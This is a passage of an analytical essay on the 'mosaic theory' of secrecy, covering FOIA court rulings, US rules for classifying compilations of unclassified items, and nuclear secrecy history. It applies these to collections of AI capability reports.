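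The AFSC's expert had also said that a significant number of entries already appeared in much the same form in a catalogue that anyone could read at a public library. The judges recognised this question of marginal risk. They wrote that if the catalogue contained the same entries in the same arrangement, "there may be no problem", but that a different arrangement might still reveal something. They suggested that the lower court look into it.

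No court has answered that question in a written ruling. By the time the case returned to the lower court after the AFSC's successful appeal, the Pentagon had replaced the bulletins with a publication that omitted some of the information. The AFSC asked for the same kind of information from the old bulletins, and the judge refused without filing a written opinion, according to Quist, who learned this from the AFSC's lawyer.

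### After September 2001

According to the legal website Just Security, agencies invoked the theory more often after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), civil liberties groups asked for the names of people the government had detained while investigating the attacks, along with their lawyers' names and details of the arrests. Officials predicted that a complete list would give terrorist groups a composite picture of the investigation. Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges accepted this argument under an exemption for law enforcement records. The third, David Tatel, objected that his colleagues had deferred to predictions the government had not adequately explained.

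Two other appeals courts disagreed over deportation hearings. The chief immigration judge had ordered judges to close every hearing that the government considered of "special interest" to the investigation. The government argued that small details, such as how someone had entered the country, could help terrorists work out what investigators knew. In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), the Sixth Circuit ruled that closing every such hearing violated the First Amendment. It took the danger seriously, but thought the government could ask to close particular hearings and worried that the mosaic argument had no obvious limit. Later that year, the Third Circuit upheld the same order in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* because its majority would not second-guess officials on national security. The Supreme Court declined to hear the second case, so it never resolved the disagreement.

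The two courts disagreed less about whether mosaics exist than about who should bear the risk of uncertainty. If nobody can tell in advance which hearing contains the revealing detail, reviewing each hearing separately may miss it, while closing every hearing will hide a great deal of harmless information. Restricting a whole collection because of a few unidentified combinations is like closing every hearing.

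### Operation Mosaic and the Shapiro lawsuits

The FBI once tested the theory on its own records. According to the historian Ryan Shapiro, whose claims appear in *Shapiro v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Operation Mosaic was a research and public relations effort in the mid-to-late 1970s. FBI staff reviewed material the Bureau had already released under FOIA. William Webster, then the FBI's director, wrote in 1982 that they had found harmless-looking information that could reveal clues to the identity of sources or the extent of an investigation when combined with records released at another time or with what the requester already knew.

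This is the closest thing to an experiment in these cases, but the rulings don't include how many documents the staff reviewed, how many sources they could identify or how often they guessed wrong. FBI staff may also have been able to check their guesses against the Bureau's files, which an outsider could not do. The FBI also had an interest in the result. Shapiro believes it wanted to publicise the difficulties that the 1974 amendments caused and persuade Congress to limit them.

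Shapiro asked for the FBI's records of the test. The Bureau first reported that it had none, then identified one, in a file containing Webster's article that it had already given him. But an internal search sheet had listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive to a related request. The FBI later explained that these were either irrelevant or destroyed. In December 2019, the D.C. Circuit found this explanation inadequate in *Ryan Noah Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* and sent the case back. The court also wanted to know more about three other files containing the words "Operation Mosaic". The FBI had said only that they concerned counterintelligence and organised crime, the two areas where Webster thought the mosaic effect was perhaps greatest. The court ruled on the quality of the FBI's search and did not assess whether the test had worked.

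Another of Shapiro's lawsuits shows where one judge set a limit. FOIA lets the FBI treat a few very sensitive records, such as some about informants, as not subject to the law and reply that it has no records. Shapiro asked for the FBI's notes on how it had handled earlier requests, which could reveal whether a "no records" answer was literally true. The FBI initially withheld all such notes about requests for investigative files from the previous 25 years.

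The court rejected that policy in 2016. The Justice Department had used the special exclusion for only 0.23% of requests in the most recent year, so the FBI was trying to "amass a haystack in which to hide" a few sensitive notes. The FBI then limited its claim to 42 of Shapiro's own requests. He had filed hundreds of related requests about animal rights extremism, and the FBI argued that the notes, read alongside those requests, would show whom it was investigating.

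In *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* (2017), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted the narrower claim, ruling that the FBI had met its "modest burden" of showing logically how release might help people evade the law. He also warned that at one level the theory has "little or no limit", because almost anything an agency does could be a tiny piece of some mosaic. The FBI also claimed that releasing case file numbers would let people draw a "heat map" of its investigations. The judge agreed that this was possible in principle but found too little evidence to decide.

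The second version of the FBI's claim was better because it specified the pieces of information, the other information they could be combined with, and the conclusion a reader could draw. A critic of a collection of capability reports could meet the same standard, for instance by naming two reports that contain the same test score and showing which model the score identifies.

### Is the theory sound?

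David Pozen wrote the first detailed study of the theory as a law student. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* appeared in the Yale Law Journal in 2005. Its abstract, reprinted in Resource Connection (2005), calls the theory "essentially valid" but criticises how agencies and courts have applied it. Pozen thought agencies made unfalsifiable claims that conflicted with FOIA's text and purpose and invited abuse. He wanted judges to examine mosaic claims more closely.

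Courts allowed the CIA's total budget for 1947 to be withheld, which Schulhofer lists among the exceptionally far-fetched claims they accepted. If an agency argues that such a figure could complete an adversary's mosaic, it can't name the other pieces without revealing them. No outcome would show that the agency was wrong, either. If it withholds the figure and nothing bad happens, secrecy may have worked, and if it releases the figure and nothing bad seems to happen, an adversary may be using it quietly.

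Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a description but becomes controversial when governments use it to justify withholding records, silencing people or collecting information about them. Justifying such policies also requires premises about how likely someone is to combine the pieces of information, how much harm that would do and how much harm secrecy would do, none of which the theory provides.

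One argument for deferring to officials is that an item's importance in a mosaic depends on other items, so only someone who knows those items can judge it, and a judge usually doesn't. A mistaken release is also hard to reverse, while a court can correct mistaken secrecy later. Supporters can also point out that Congress expected judges to give agencies' affidavits substantial weight. The Department of Justice cites a Seventh Circuit ruling that Congress did not intend judges to make a fresh decision about every classified document.

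Schulhofer answered that officials have expertise but also bureaucratic reasons to prefer secrecy. Judges can get expert advice, and they have more practice than officials at weighing secrecy against openness. He also pointed to a Seventh Circuit decision that is awkward for the argument from expertise. The court let the CIA withhold everything it had gathered from public sources because the agency's own reviewers might miss a clue that a foreign intelligence service would catch. If the experts can't tell which items are dangerous, their knowledge of the other pieces is a weaker reason to trust their judgement.

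Closer inspection has exposed mistakes in what the government withheld. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) describes a *Washington Post* request for records of the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The dispute covered 2,000 documents and 14,000 pages, so the court took the unusual step of appointing an outside expert to review a sample. After that review, seven years into the lawsuit, the Pentagon re-examined some of the documents and released many of them, including one that contained the text of an Associated Press news report.

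### How closely judges check

Perlin tested whether the quality of the government's evidence affects who wins. She collected rulings on Exemption 1 issued after December 2009 and scored the agency's written submissions from 0 to 3. A submission scored 0 if it offered little more than standard phrases, such as that the records contained intelligence sources and methods. It scored 3 if it described a specific harm and explained how disclosure would cause it. She scored the submissions without looking at the outcomes and gave the government the benefit of the doubt. Ten students then scored a random set, and their average for each submission matched hers.

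| Quality of the submission | Rulings | Government won | Undecided | Government lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76.2%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69.2%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85.4%) | 4 | 2 |

The government won 84 of the 106 rulings and lost five. Its success rate was nine percentage points higher with clearly adequate submissions than with clearly inadequate ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. Only 21 rulings involved clearly inadequate submissions, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The study also covered Exemption 1 claims in general, not just those that relied on the mosaic theory. A more secure finding is that judges accepted 16 of the 21 claims for which the government had provided almost no explanation. Judges could have asked for more information but did so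 in only a small minority of cases.

A 2025 ruling shows that the test is still easy for the government to meet. In *Turse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, the investigative journalist Nick Turse sought a military review of a 2018 drone strike in Somalia that killed a woman and her four-year-old daughter. The military withheld parts of its investigation report and relied on five provisions of the executive order on classification, including the one that covers compilations of unclassified items. The judge didn't identify the items in his opinion or explain what they would reveal together. He asked only whether the military had "plausibly asserted" that it had classified the information properly. He quoted an earlier ruling that courts won't second-guess an agency's conclusions "even when they are speculative to some extent", and declined to inspect the records himself.

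A government win therefore usually means that a judge found an official's prediction plausible. The judges in these cases did not require evidence that an adversary had ever assembled the pieces. Apart from the Third Circuit's interest in the library catalogue, they paid little attention to how much a government list would add to what an adversary could already find. A government loss is also weak evidence that disclosure is safe, since the Pentagon lost *Florence* on a rule about separating entries.

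Perlin suggested requiring agencies to report a probability when they make these claims. Nobody could check one estimate on its own, because an event with a 10% chance may or may not happen. But judges could compare hundreds of an agency's estimates with what happened, at least for harms that eventually become visible.

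## Government rules for classifying compilations of unclassified items

The officials whose predictions the judges accepted also had to follow written rules on when harmless items can become classified together. As written, the current rules require an official to identify what the combination reveals, which is more than the judges usually required. But specialists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether a set of unclassified items should ever be classified.

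### The test in the executive order

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs most of the information that the US government classifies as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. It defines a *compilation* as an aggregation of existing unclassified items. Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that passes two tests:

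- The association itself meets the order's normal standards for classification.
- The individual items do not otherwise reveal it.

An agency that withholds a classified record under FOIA has to establish that the record meets the normal standards, including damage that an official can identify or describe. Three of the order's categories could cover findings about dangerous AI capabilities: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction. Officials who significantly doubt that something needs classifying must leave it unclassified, although the order creates no right to enforce this in court.

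Suppose an unclassified staff list shows that an engineer works on a secret aircraft, and an unclassified conference programme shows that she specialises in one type of radar. Together they suggest that the aircraft carries that radar. An official could classify the two documents as a set if an enemy could use this fact to cause damage that the official can describe. If the programme already linked her radar work to the aircraft, the set would not qualify, because one document would reveal the connection by itself. A large number of documents about the aircraft would not be enough on its own to justify classifying them as a set.

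The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), which sets binding rules for carrying out the order, specifies who decides whether to classify a compilation. Most staff can only apply decisions that a senior official has already made, usually by following a written guide. If a compilation reveals something new that may need classifying, they must refer it to an official with the authority to classify information for the first time. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) tells those officials to include their decisions about compilations in the guides and to review the guides at least every five years.

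The guides matter because staff who follow earlier decisions do nearly all the classifying. In 2017, agencies reported 58,501 new classification decisions and 49 million that applied existing ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The oversight office has not published government-wide totals since because the agencies' data were so poor.

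The order remains in force in late 2026. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, published in August 2026, that the order defines the classification rules. *ISOO Notices* includes further guidance on classification markings from September 28. A president could still change the test without Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* lists 20 executive orders on classified information between 1940 and 2010, and new ones often repealed their predecessors' policies. The wording of section 1.7(e) has lasted longer than most of these rules, since it also appeared in George W. Bush's 2003 order.

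### Quist's case against classifying compilations

Quist was a classification officer at the Oak Ridge K-25 Site in Tennessee when he wrote his 1991 paper for the Department of Energy. He began by distinguishing compilers who only gather information from those who add expert knowledge to it.

A compiler who only gathers information might copy land records onto a township map, tabulate the road distances between a state's cities, or list the titles of an agency's reports. A clerk who knew nothing about the subject could do any of these. The result may be convenient, but it contains nothing that wasn't in the sources. An expert compiler adds what Quist called "substantive value", for instance by choosing the reliable figures for a technical handbook or judging the accuracy of earlier work in a review article. Quist thought officials should treat the expert's additions like any other new information,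 and consider what they reveal together with the older material.

He proposed that the clerk's kind of compilation should be unclassified if every component, including the contextual information, is unclassified.

Quist based this on the "keystone" principle, which appeared in several of the Department of Energy's classification guides. It forbids officials to divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. If officials cut a secret photograph into jigsaw pieces and release every piece, anyone can put the photograph back together, so at least one important piece has to stay secret. He inferred that if every piece is properly unclassified, the assembled picture can't be secret. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme at the time, had reached the same conclusion in a 1958 bulletin: "A compilation of unclassified information is unclassified."

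Quist acknowledged that compilations sometimes reveal secrets. He thought this usually meant that somebody had made a mistake earlier and should now classify one or more of the pieces. To avoid such mistakes, an official should assume that the reader is an expert who knows everything the government has already released on the subject. The keystone argument is therefore about what officials should do, and it doesn't show that items they have already released are harmless together.

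Quist also argued on practical grounds that an adversary who can get the separate items can compile them without spying, so classifying the government's own compilation costs money and may protect nothing. People also take the whole classification system less seriously when officials classify information they obviously can't protect.

One possible exception was a compilation that took a great deal of work. Governments sometimes classify scientific data that an adversary could produce by well-known methods, to make the adversary spend the time and money. Quist mentioned a Manhattan Project guideline that put "substantial effort" at 15 person-years. He considered a similar rule for compilations but rejected it because scientific data take expertise to produce, while a clerk's compilation takes only labour. He added that most American courts didn't count labour when deciding whether a compilation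 deserved copyright, and that trade secret law was similar.

This is one of the weaker parts of his argument. Copyright law rewards original work, so it can reasonably disregard routine labor, but an adversary saves the same 15 person-years whether clerks or physicists would have done the work. A better reason to reject the exception today is that a compilation may save an adversary much less time than the compiler spent, because an AI system might be able to find and sort the documents in an afternoon.

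### Do zero damages sum to zero?

Quist supported his rule with arithmetic. Suppose releasing one Confidential item does 1 unit of damage. Releasing an unclassified item does none, by definition, so releasing any number of them together does none either.

One problem is that an unclassified item may still do some damage, since officials only judged that the damage wouldn't be large or definite enough to justify classification. If 200 unclassified items each did 0.01 units of damage, together they would do 2 units, twice as much as the Confidential item. Rounding small damages to zero can therefore be enough to make the argument fail, even if damages do add.

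A more serious problem is that the damage from releasing a set of items often isn't the sum of the damage from releasing each one, as in the earlier example of an attacker who needs two facts. Quist recognised this when he discussed whether a large set of Confidential items should become Secret. He pointed out that releasing 100 access codes for the same computer would probably do little more damage than releasing one. In that example the set does less damage than the sum, but his argument also allows a set to do more.

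The damage from individual releases adds up to the total if each is measured given everything already public at the time. Suppose the attacker who needs two facts has a 1% chance of finding each unaided. Releasing the first raises the chance of having both from 0.01% to 1%, a gain of 0.99 percentage points. Releasing the second raises it from 1% to 100%, a gain of 99 points. The gains add up to 99.99 points, the full effect of releasing both. If every release adds zero when measured this way, the total must be zero.

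This version fits Quist's advice to assume a reader who already knows everything public. But it attributes almost all the damage to whichever fact is released second, even though the two facts are equally important. It also requires someone who knows what is already public and can stop the second release. A government department may have such a person, but the publishers of AI capability reports don't.

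Quist also noted in a footnote that his reasoning might fail if officials had to balance risks against benefits, because the risks of several items might add up while some of their benefits were identical and should count only once. Suppose five reports each carry 1 unit of risk and each gives defenders the same warning, worth 3 units. Publishing any one does more good than harm, but publishing all five creates 5 units of risk for the same 3 units of benefit. Quist thought his other arguments still held despite this objection. The objection matters more for capability reports, because publishers who weigh risks against benefits may release a report without believing that its risk is zero.

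### The case for classifying compilations

The Defense Department's 1982 regulation stated, as Quist did, that compilations of unclassified items should normally stay unclassified, but it differed from Quist on the exceptions. It said officials might have to classify a compilation "in unusual circumstances" if the combination provided an "added factor". One classification specialist gave the example of items that become sensitive when associated with one another.

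Quist accepted that associations can be secret, but he treated them as a separate subject and assumed that the compilations covered by his rule contained none. When Ronald Reagan's 1982 order told officials to consider information "in the context of other information", some people took this as support for classifying compilations, but Quist thought it referred only to associations. The present wording of section 1.7(e), which requires an association or relationship, is therefore closer to his position than the old phrase "added factor" was. The remedies still differ, because section 1.7(e) allows officials to leave every item unclassified and restrict only the compilation, while the keystone principle requires them to classify at least one item.

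Quist's remedy can produce more secrecy. If a list of research titles reveals a secret trend, he would have officials classify individual titles or summaries until the list no longer reveals it. An engineer who needs one of those reports may then be unable to find it. Restricting only the list would leave each title available to the people who need it, but an adversary who can obtain the titles can rebuild the list, as Quist repeatedly pointed out.

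In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission told a contractor to give a file of separate Secret documents Top Secret protection if someone could calculate Top Secret information from their combined contents. Quist considered this improper, but it had an advantage over classifying a list of public titles because the documents were already secret, so extra security around the file could make them harder to combine.

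The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear facilities, took a position between the two. Its guidance, as Quist quoted it, was that compilations were generally unclassified unless compiling them added something, such as the fact that the information is complete for its purpose or that it represents an official evaluation. Quist cited this as similar to his own rule, but the example about completeness conflicts with it, because a clerk can make a list complete without any expertise, and readers then know that there is nothing else to look for. Readers of an official evaluation learn which claims the government believes, which is much like the expert selection that Quist accepted as added value.

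Quist also suggested that the Defense Department needed the idea of an added factor because its staff marked the classification of each paragraph separately. They could easily miss what two paragraphs revealed together, and would then have to call the whole document a classified compilation to correct the mistake. Quist admitted that this was an oversimplification. The current order still requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified.

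Criticism of the Defense Department's practice goes back at least to 1956, when a committee appointed by the Secretary of Defense investigated how the department classified information. C. A. Coolidge, a former Assistant Secretary of Defense, chaired it, and the other members were senior retired officers from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. The Coolidge Committee cited the classification of compilations of unclassified data as an example of the department's attempt "to do the impossible" by keeping secret what it could no longer withhold. Quist gave this conclusion particular weight because of the members' extensive experience with classified information.

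In July 2008, by contrast, the Navy told officials to consider classifying compilations whenever they updated a classification guide. It did so in a dozen instructions covering many dozens of guides, citing the large volume of data on its networks and websites. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported the change, warned that such decisions are even more subjective than ordinary classification decisions and that the policy lends itself to misuse.

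The Navy's reason can support either restricting compilations or leaving them unrestricted. More data online means more combinations that might reveal something, and officials are unlikely to have considered most of them when they released each item. But an adversary with a search engine can also find anything on a public website, which was the Coolidge Committee's objection. The argument for restricting a compilation is stronger when its items are on an internal network, because outsiders can't easily assemble it.

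### How many missile silos?

A puzzle that Quist took from a 1982 article by E. Smith shows how hard it is to set a limit. Suppose the location of one American missile silo is unclassified, but a list of all 500 locations is classified. Should a list of 23 be classified, or a list of 498 or 499?

Adding zeros gives the wrong answer, because it would make the full list unclassified. Section 1.7(e) doesn't fit the puzzle very well either. A list of 500 locations might reveal a pattern, which would count as a relationship, but the danger may simply be that an attacker knows where every missile is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's point about completeness fits better, but it covers only the full list, and someone with 499 locations could do almost as much damage.

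A limit on the size of an unclassified list has to come from a decision about what the secrecy is meant to protect. Suppose a country has 500 missiles, each in its own silo, and believes that 50 surviving missiles would be enough to deter an attack. Suppose also that an attacker can destroy any silo whose location it knows. An attacker with 450 locations would still face 50 missiles, so the 451st location would be the first to weaken the deterrent. In practice the danger would grow more gradually, because some attacks would miss and the country wouldn't be certain how many missiles it needed. The limit would still depend on a military judgement that can't be made from the list alone.

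Even a well-chosen limit fails if officials apply it to each document separately. If any list of 23 silos is unclassified, 22 lists could together cover all 500. The trial judge in *Taylor* had made a similar point about the Army's readiness ratings.

The Atomic Energy Commission suggested a way around this in 1959. It was concerned about shipping and production records, which each showed a trivial amount of material but could together reveal an important total. The Commission told officials to classify enough of the individual records that combining the rest would not reveal anything important. For the silos, officials would choose 50 locations to keep secret and could release the other 450. A list of 23 would then be classified only if it contained at least one of the secret 50.

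This solves the puzzle by dropping its first assumption, that the location of a single silo is always unclassified. It works only if officials reserve the 50 before releasing too many, and if nobody else can discover them. Quist found similar difficulties when he considered a rule that 100 Confidential items together count as Secret. An employee cleared only for Confidential material could read one report with 60 items and another with 50, and would then hold Secret information without anyone breaking a rule.

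Omitting a capability report can reveal something about its contents. If a government institute published the scores of every well-known free model except Model M, readers might guess that Model M had done alarmingly well. The institute could avoid this by regularly leaving out several models, including weak ones, but defenders would then lose those scores too.

### The six reports under both views

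If the US government had produced all six reports about Model M, how officials should treat the collection would depend partly on what the compiler did with the reports.

| What the compiler does | Quist's approach | Section 1.7(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the six reports in one folder | Leave the folder unclassified and correct any report that officials should have withheld | Classify the folder if it reveals a damaging link that no single report contains |
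| Sorts the models by their published scores | The same, because a clerk could do it | Classify the ranking if it would do describable damage and no single report gives it |
| Adds a note that the unnamed model in report 3 is Model M | Judge the note as new information | Judge the note as new information |
| Tests many elicitation methods and keeps only the one that works | Judge what the expert's selection reveals | Judge the test results as new information |

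The two approaches differ most over the plain folder. Reports 3 and 4 together link the elicitation method to Model M, which no single report does, so the folder meets that part of the section 1.7(e) test. Officials would still have to show that the link could damage national security. If the method raised Model M's score only slightly, they would probably have to leave the folder unclassified.

Quist would look for the mistake in the reports. Since report 4 was already public, the reviewer of report 3 should have noticed the matching score and removed or rounded it. If done in time, this is better than restricting the folder because it prevents all readers, including those who find the reports through a search engine, from using the score to connect them, and it leaves the rest of both reports available.

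Once both reports are public, his remedy can do little. US government rules on declassified information reflect the same difficulty. An agency head can make such information secret again only if the government can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it. For material on a website, the Information Security Oversight Office tells agencies to consider how often people accessed it and whether anyone copied, cited or publicised it. A report that has been online for a year would often fail that test, and withdrawing it could create an attention hazard.

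Restricting the folder might still delay some attackers. Quist assumed an expert reader who knows everything already public, which is sensible for a foreign intelligence service. Such a reader gains almost nothing from the folder, but someone less skilled could gain a great deal. Quist's argument is therefore stronger against restrictions aimed at capable states than against those aimed at novices. But a restriction aimed at novices only has to make the link harder to find, so it can't be justified by claiming that the link is secret.

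### Information the order does not cover

Most collections of capability reports fall outside these rules. The 2009 White House order defines "information" to include only material that the US government owns, produces, commissions or controls. OpenAI's system cards don't become government information just because they describe a danger to national security. If a university or private citizen gathers public reports from developers and evaluators, section 1.7(e) doesn't let officials classify the result.

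If an agency made the same collection for its own use, the government would have produced it, so officials could classify the agency's copy if it met the test, even while an identical private copy stayed online. Quist thought the ownership requirement ruled out classifying a clerk's compilation, since the government doesn't keep unclassified items under the controls it uses for secrets. The present order allows classification if the compilation reveals a damaging association, but this would protect only what the private copy didn't already show.

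Government contractors and grant recipients are a borderline case. If they produce information in that role and believe it needs classifying, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. An independent evaluator that tests models under a federal contract could therefore come under the rules for that work but not for its privately funded reports.

The government is also producing capability findings that are individually classified from the start, so officials don't need section 1.7(e) to protect them. On June 2, 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ordered agencies to develop a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies may share their assessments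 with developers and researchers where appropriate. Developers can voluntarily give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order creates no power to license or block a release.

The main exception to the system of executive orders is information about nuclear weapons, which is governed by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Quist noted that the Restricted Data category has no explicit requirement that the government own or control the information.

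## Case histories from nuclear secrecy

*Restricted Data*, a category of nuclear information in the Atomic Energy Act, is the part of American law that comes closest to covering a private collection of public facts. Officials have enforced nuclear secrecy since the 1940s, so in some cases readers can compare the harm officials predicted with what happened over the following decades.

### Secret from the moment of creation

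According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, a page of definitions, the category covers all information about three subjects:

- The design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons.
- The production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium and certain kinds of uranium.
- The use of that material to produce energy.

The only exception is information that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category.

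Quist explained in *Security Classification of Information* that information is classified as soon as someone produces it if it meets the definition of Restricted Data. No official has to make a decision, so specialists call it "born classified". Private citizens can create Restricted Data because the government doesn't have to own the information, but the Atomic Energy Act forbids them to share it with anyone who lacks authorisation, and they may lose the right to keep it. An AI developer that tests whether its model can help design a nuclear weapon could therefore produce Restricted Data without seeing a government document.

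The first draft of the 1946 Act controlled nuclear technology but left the basic science unrestricted. Congress found the line between them hard to draw and ended up controlling nearly everything. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, quotes President Truman, who had argued that the bomb involved "forces of nature too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts". The 1954 Act kept the category of controlled information but made declassification easier by letting officials release information that posed no "undue risk". The 1946 Act had required that release not adversely affect security at all.

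In practice, the government has mostly asked people to comply. In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, four companies stopped their private research on enriching uranium at the Commission's request. Under a 1998 regulation, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify privately produced information as Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. The first such classification, in June 2001, covered information about a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

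It is less clear whether the category covers a compilation of items that are all public. The Act excludes declassified data, so a compilation of declassified items would qualify only if the combination counted as new data. The keystone principle implies that it shouldn't, but the government argued in the *Progressive* case that it should.

### The Smyth Report (1945)

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released a history of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth had compiled it from secret work at sites across the country.

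Smyth recalled in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962) that publishing an official account had appealed both to people who wanted to reveal as much as possible and to those who wanted to reveal as little as possible. The first group thought the bomb had changed world politics so much that the public had to know about it. The second thought complete secrecy was impossible with so many people involved, and that an official account would limit what anyone else could disclose. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in the report's foreword that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without authorisation faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. The historian Alex Wellerstein concluded that "disclosure could be a form of control as well" in his book on nuclear secrecy, quoted in Secrecy News (2021).

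Groves ordered classification rules for the Smyth Report, and his adviser Richard Tolman checked the final draft against them paragraph by paragraph. According to *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012), they kept the basic nuclear physics but cut almost everything about designing the bomb, along with the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. The report gave two paragraphs to Hanford, the plutonium production site, which had consumed a fifth of the project's resources. Groves also wanted the report to name more scientists, because he feared that people who felt denied credit would give away secrets while claiming it.

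Groves worried less about revealing the overall picture, such as which methods of producing bomb material had worked, than about revealing technical details. He thought people could easily learn the former from newspapers. On his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein notes that some critics at the time thought Groves had this backwards, because anyone who used the overall picture as a road map would discover the details along the way. The report is an example of expert selection because it showed other countries which expensive methods were worth trying.

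The project's staff later tried to withdraw a sentence saying that an unforeseen effect had nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from operating. The sentence appeared in the first edition, of about 1,000 copies, but not in the second, which Princeton University Press published that September. The Soviet translation was supposedly based on the Princeton edition, but it contained the sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet expert had studied the report in great detail.

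If the translators had compared the two editions, they would have learned from the deletion which sentence the Americans regretted publishing. But a reader of Wellerstein's blog found the sentence in the 1945 British edition, so the translators could have copied it from there without noticing the deletion.

Officials mainly feared that other countries would build a bomb sooner. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it had also had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Smyth thought nobody could work out how much American publications or espionage had helped foreign programmes. He thought both probably mattered less than knowing the basic physics and being certain that a bomb could work. The scientific world knew the physics by 1940, and the bombing of Hiroshima showed that a bomb could work. In Bostrom's terms, Smyth thought the idea hazard was probably larger than the data hazard.

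Smyth was defending his own report, but his comparison with the hydrogen bomb was reasonable. The United States had released no official information about the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union still built one quickly. This suggests that withholding the Smyth Report would have caused only a limited delay, which Smyth put at a few months or perhaps a year or two. It doesn't prove that the report was harmless, because espionage may have helped with the hydrogen bomb too. Smyth thought the report's benefits were clearer, because he found it hard to see how the public could otherwise have debated whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy.

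### A student's bomb design (1976)

John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, wanted to test the weapons designer Ted Taylor's claim that the only real barrier to making a crude atomic bomb was getting the plutonium or enriched uranium. Phillips used declassified books and reports, worked out some of the physics himself, and telephoned contractors and chemical companies under false pretences. Lange writes in *Rally 'Round the Cannon* that Phillips also guessed part of the design. His paper therefore drew on his own training and on people he had misled, as well as on public documents.

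Phillips's adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave the paper an A and removed it from circulation. Dyson thought the design was too sketchy for anyone to say whether the bomb would have exploded. He was more alarmed by Phillips's description of how he had obtained the information, because a 20-year-old had collected it so quickly and easily.

The federal government never seized Phillips's paper, although a later article in Time reported that the government had classified it and that it "became a top-secret document" once Phillips had assembled his public sources. Classification would have made the case an ideal example of the mosaic theory. Time also reported that Pakistani agents had tried to kidnap Phillips. Someone from the Pakistani embassy did try to buy the design in February 1977, and Phillips went to the FBI. According to Lange, the French also asked for a copy, and Phillips refused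 both requests.

The Pakistani request is evidence that a foreign official thought the paper might be worth having. It is weak evidence of whether the paper would have saved Pakistan any time, and there is no later harm to measure because Phillips never handed it over.

### United States v. Progressive (1979)

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, thought that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of the debate about nuclear weapons. He had no security clearance (*The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, Physics Today), but he pieced together how the bomb works from public sources and what The Christian Science Monitor called "cagey interviewing of unsuspecting scientists".

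On February 27, 1979, *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite the article. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

Judge Robert Warren's ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) summarises both sides' arguments. The government argued that it could classify information from the public domain if the information threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm "when drawn together, synthesized and collated". This argument applied the mosaic theory to a private citizen. The government also claimed that the article contained a core of information nobody had published before. In *'Born Classified'*, a *New York Law Journal* column, Goodale (1979)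 explained that under the government's theory, it didn't have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information. Morland and the magazine replied that any diligent person could find everything in the article, and that other countries already had the information or could get it.

The experts disagreed. Bethe, whose own article the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts Morland described. According to another sworn statement, excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, eleven lines of the manuscript contained the basic secret. Experts on the other side thought an independent panel might well agree with the magazine, given what competent scientists could work out for themselves from public documents. Warren decided not to appoint one because he thought it would only add more opinions.

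He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. As an example of how progress can stall, he cited French physicists in the late 1930s who failed to take full account of a simple step in the nuclear chain reaction, an oversight nobody else noticed for about a year. He also pointed out that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, although the United States had first exploded one about 26 years earlier.

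Warren thought Morland's skill had added something even where the facts were public, because Morland had to recognise which information was relevant and make the right guesses. Other public sources suggested several possible designs, and none correctly described the American one. Warren found that the article was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in print, but also that it contained important concepts that weren't public. His ruling therefore doesn't establish that someone can create a secret just by assembling public facts.

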